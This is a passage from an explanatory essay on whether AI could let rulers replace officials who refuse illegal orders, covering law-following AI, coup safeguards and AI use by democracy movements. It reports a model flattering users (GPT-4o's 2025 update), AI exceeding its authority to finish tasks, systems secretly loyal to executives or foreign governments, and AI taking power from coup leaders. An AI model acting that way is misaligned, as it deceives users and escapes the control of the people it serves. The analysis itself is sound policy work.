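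O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' moral values partly because, in a republic, elected representatives make the laws and independent courts interpret them. That argument is persuasive for the United States, but it is no reason to trust a junta's decrees. In a constitutional crisis, it may also be unclear which authority is lawful. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, and the robots carry out some of the head of state's illegal orders.

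Even a system that applied the law perfectly would not replace everything human officials do. Police in San Salvador released strike organisers in 1944, and Sharp advised civil servants under a dictatorship to lose files. A law-following machine would refuse an illegal massacre, but it might enforce a lawful ban on meetings without such leniency. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a related worry from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. The problem would be far worse under a junta, because an opposition's existence may depend on the police failing to enforce a law.

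The workshop's participants also feared that giving AI systems legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. A general could likewise blame the software when autonomous weapons kill protesters. Sudan's military council made a similar excuse when it blamed the killings of June 2019 on "mistakes" in carrying out its plan.

Existing law may also miss some abuses. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act can be harmless when one person does it and harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. For example, an official may be allowed to look up one citizen's public posts, but a system that did so for every citizen would create a register of opponents. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that autonomous AI escapes the law altogether, partly because punishment cannot influence it. This objection is weaker against law-following AI, which depends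 on design and testing instead of punishment.

The most serious practical objection is that a ruler could retrain the system or buy another. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but thinks some would be beyond his sole control, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically. Certified chips could also help if he could not get others and did not control the certification. These measures would not stop a well-prepared junta for long, but they might delay a coup by several days, which is as long as Kapp's lasted.

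### Unreliable servants

A separate argument is that rulers cannot rely on AI because nobody can fully control it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that developers' methods for making models behave as intended still often fail in the most advanced systems. They cite, among other cases, an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

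The update had passed OpenAI's own checks, so even a leading developer can release a model without noticing a serious fault. Handing an army to a system with hidden faults would be a serious risk, so a ruler would want people to supervise it, and those people could refuse orders. But the case concerns one chatbot from 2025 and is weak evidence about newer models, or about simpler systems that only send bills or search files. Developers are also working to fix these failures, and a junta might accept an error rate that OpenAI would not.

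A machine that disobeys a ruler is not necessarily loyal to the public. A soldier who refuses to shoot because his cousin is in the crowd is responding to the protesters, whereas a model that exceeds its authority may do so to finish its task, and could just as easily fire without permission as hold its fire. It might also disobey because it serves someone else. Forethought warns of systems secretly loyal to a company executive or a foreign government, and of coup leaders who use AI to seize power and then lose it to the AI.

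Protesters also have no obvious way to make such failures more likely. A larger crowd or a general strike can make soldiers doubt their orders, but a machine's error rate may stay the same no matter who is protesting. Unreliability might deter a ruler from automating his army, but it gives the population leverage only through the human supervisors he keeps.

Forethought therefore treats misuse as a problem that better control over AI would not solve. A commander planning a coup would find an AI system that did exactly what he wanted ideal. As systems become more reliable, a ruler has less to fear from using them, and legal limits on his orders matter more.

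### AI in the hands of movements

Opposition movements can use AI too. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports on a workshop of activists, social scientists and technologists at Harvard in December 2024. The participants thought AI could help movements detect fake accounts and doctored videos, follow police tactics, train members and write messages for different audiences. Small models that run offline might keep working during an internet shutdown.

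The most concrete example came from Russia's 2018 elections, when activists ran software on millions of hours of polling-station video to count the people entering and voting, and identified likely cases of ballot-stuffing. Volunteers could not have reviewed that much video by hand. But the software depended on video that the government could withhold, and the government then stopped releasing election footage to the public.

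Some participants also hoped that AI could identify infiltrators before they did harm, but this could easily backfire. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, ten of them informers, and its software catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would accuse about 50 innocent members along with the nine informers. Errors like that might break up a movement that depends on trust, even though a government can tolerate them.

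Most participants at a second Harvard workshop, held in December 2025, thought that rejecting AI outright would leave movements further behind their opponents, but agreed that people should keep responsibility for strategy (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026, *AI for Democracy Movements*). Activists had already created a chatbot "candidate" in Belarus to protest against limits on the opposition, and AI newsreaders to report on repression in Venezuela in 2024. Organisers who used chatbots to contact supporters were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine.

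The participants disagreed about how much AI should help with planning. AI advice can include made-up facts and tends to match the user's views, so following it may put an activist in mortal danger. Automating routine tasks could free organisers to meet people, but newcomers often learn to organise by doing those tasks. Movements also have less money than governments and may have to rent their tools from companies they do not trust.

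Neither report shows that AI has helped a movement win. Chenoweth treats its effect on outcomes as an open question, and Chenoweth and colleagues say a research group planned its first rigorous evaluation for the autumn and winter of 2026. Even good results would probably be about recruitment or communication, which are much easier to measure than a ruler's decision to leave. AI might help a movement find supporters among the technicians or officers a ruler still needs, but it cannot make him need the labour of people he has already replaced.

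### Safeguards before replacement

Most of these protections have to exist before machines replace human staff. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say governments must verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before entrusting them with power. Forethought wants its safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. An earlier deadline would be safer, so that each ministry or military unit has its safeguards before it loses the people who could refuse orders. Those people are also the most likely to notice and object if a ruler tries to remove a safeguard, and once they are gone, he may need only a technician to change the settings.

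For a ministry, this means that independent testers have approved the system, that courts and legislators can read its records, and that no single office can retrain it. The police and the army need stricter rules, because a mistake there may be irreversible. Limits on how much force one person can command, and rules about who must approve its use, should come before the weapons. Forethought notes that only a departmental directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the government could rescind it at any time. A statute would be harder to remove, and Congress could write one into the bills it passes every year for the military and the intelligence agencies.

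The simplest safeguard would be to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most, such as authorising force and making arrests. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of broad bans on government AI, because AI could improve public services, foreign rivals will use it, and officials may need it to supervise other AI. These are good reasons to automate much of a tax office's work, but weaker reasons to remove the last officer who can refuse to fire on a crowd, especially in a country whose army has taken power before.

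People who already live under a junta cannot expect it to pass such laws. Their best remaining protection may be conditions that foreign suppliers set before a sale, because suppliers have little control over chips they have delivered or a model the generals have copied.
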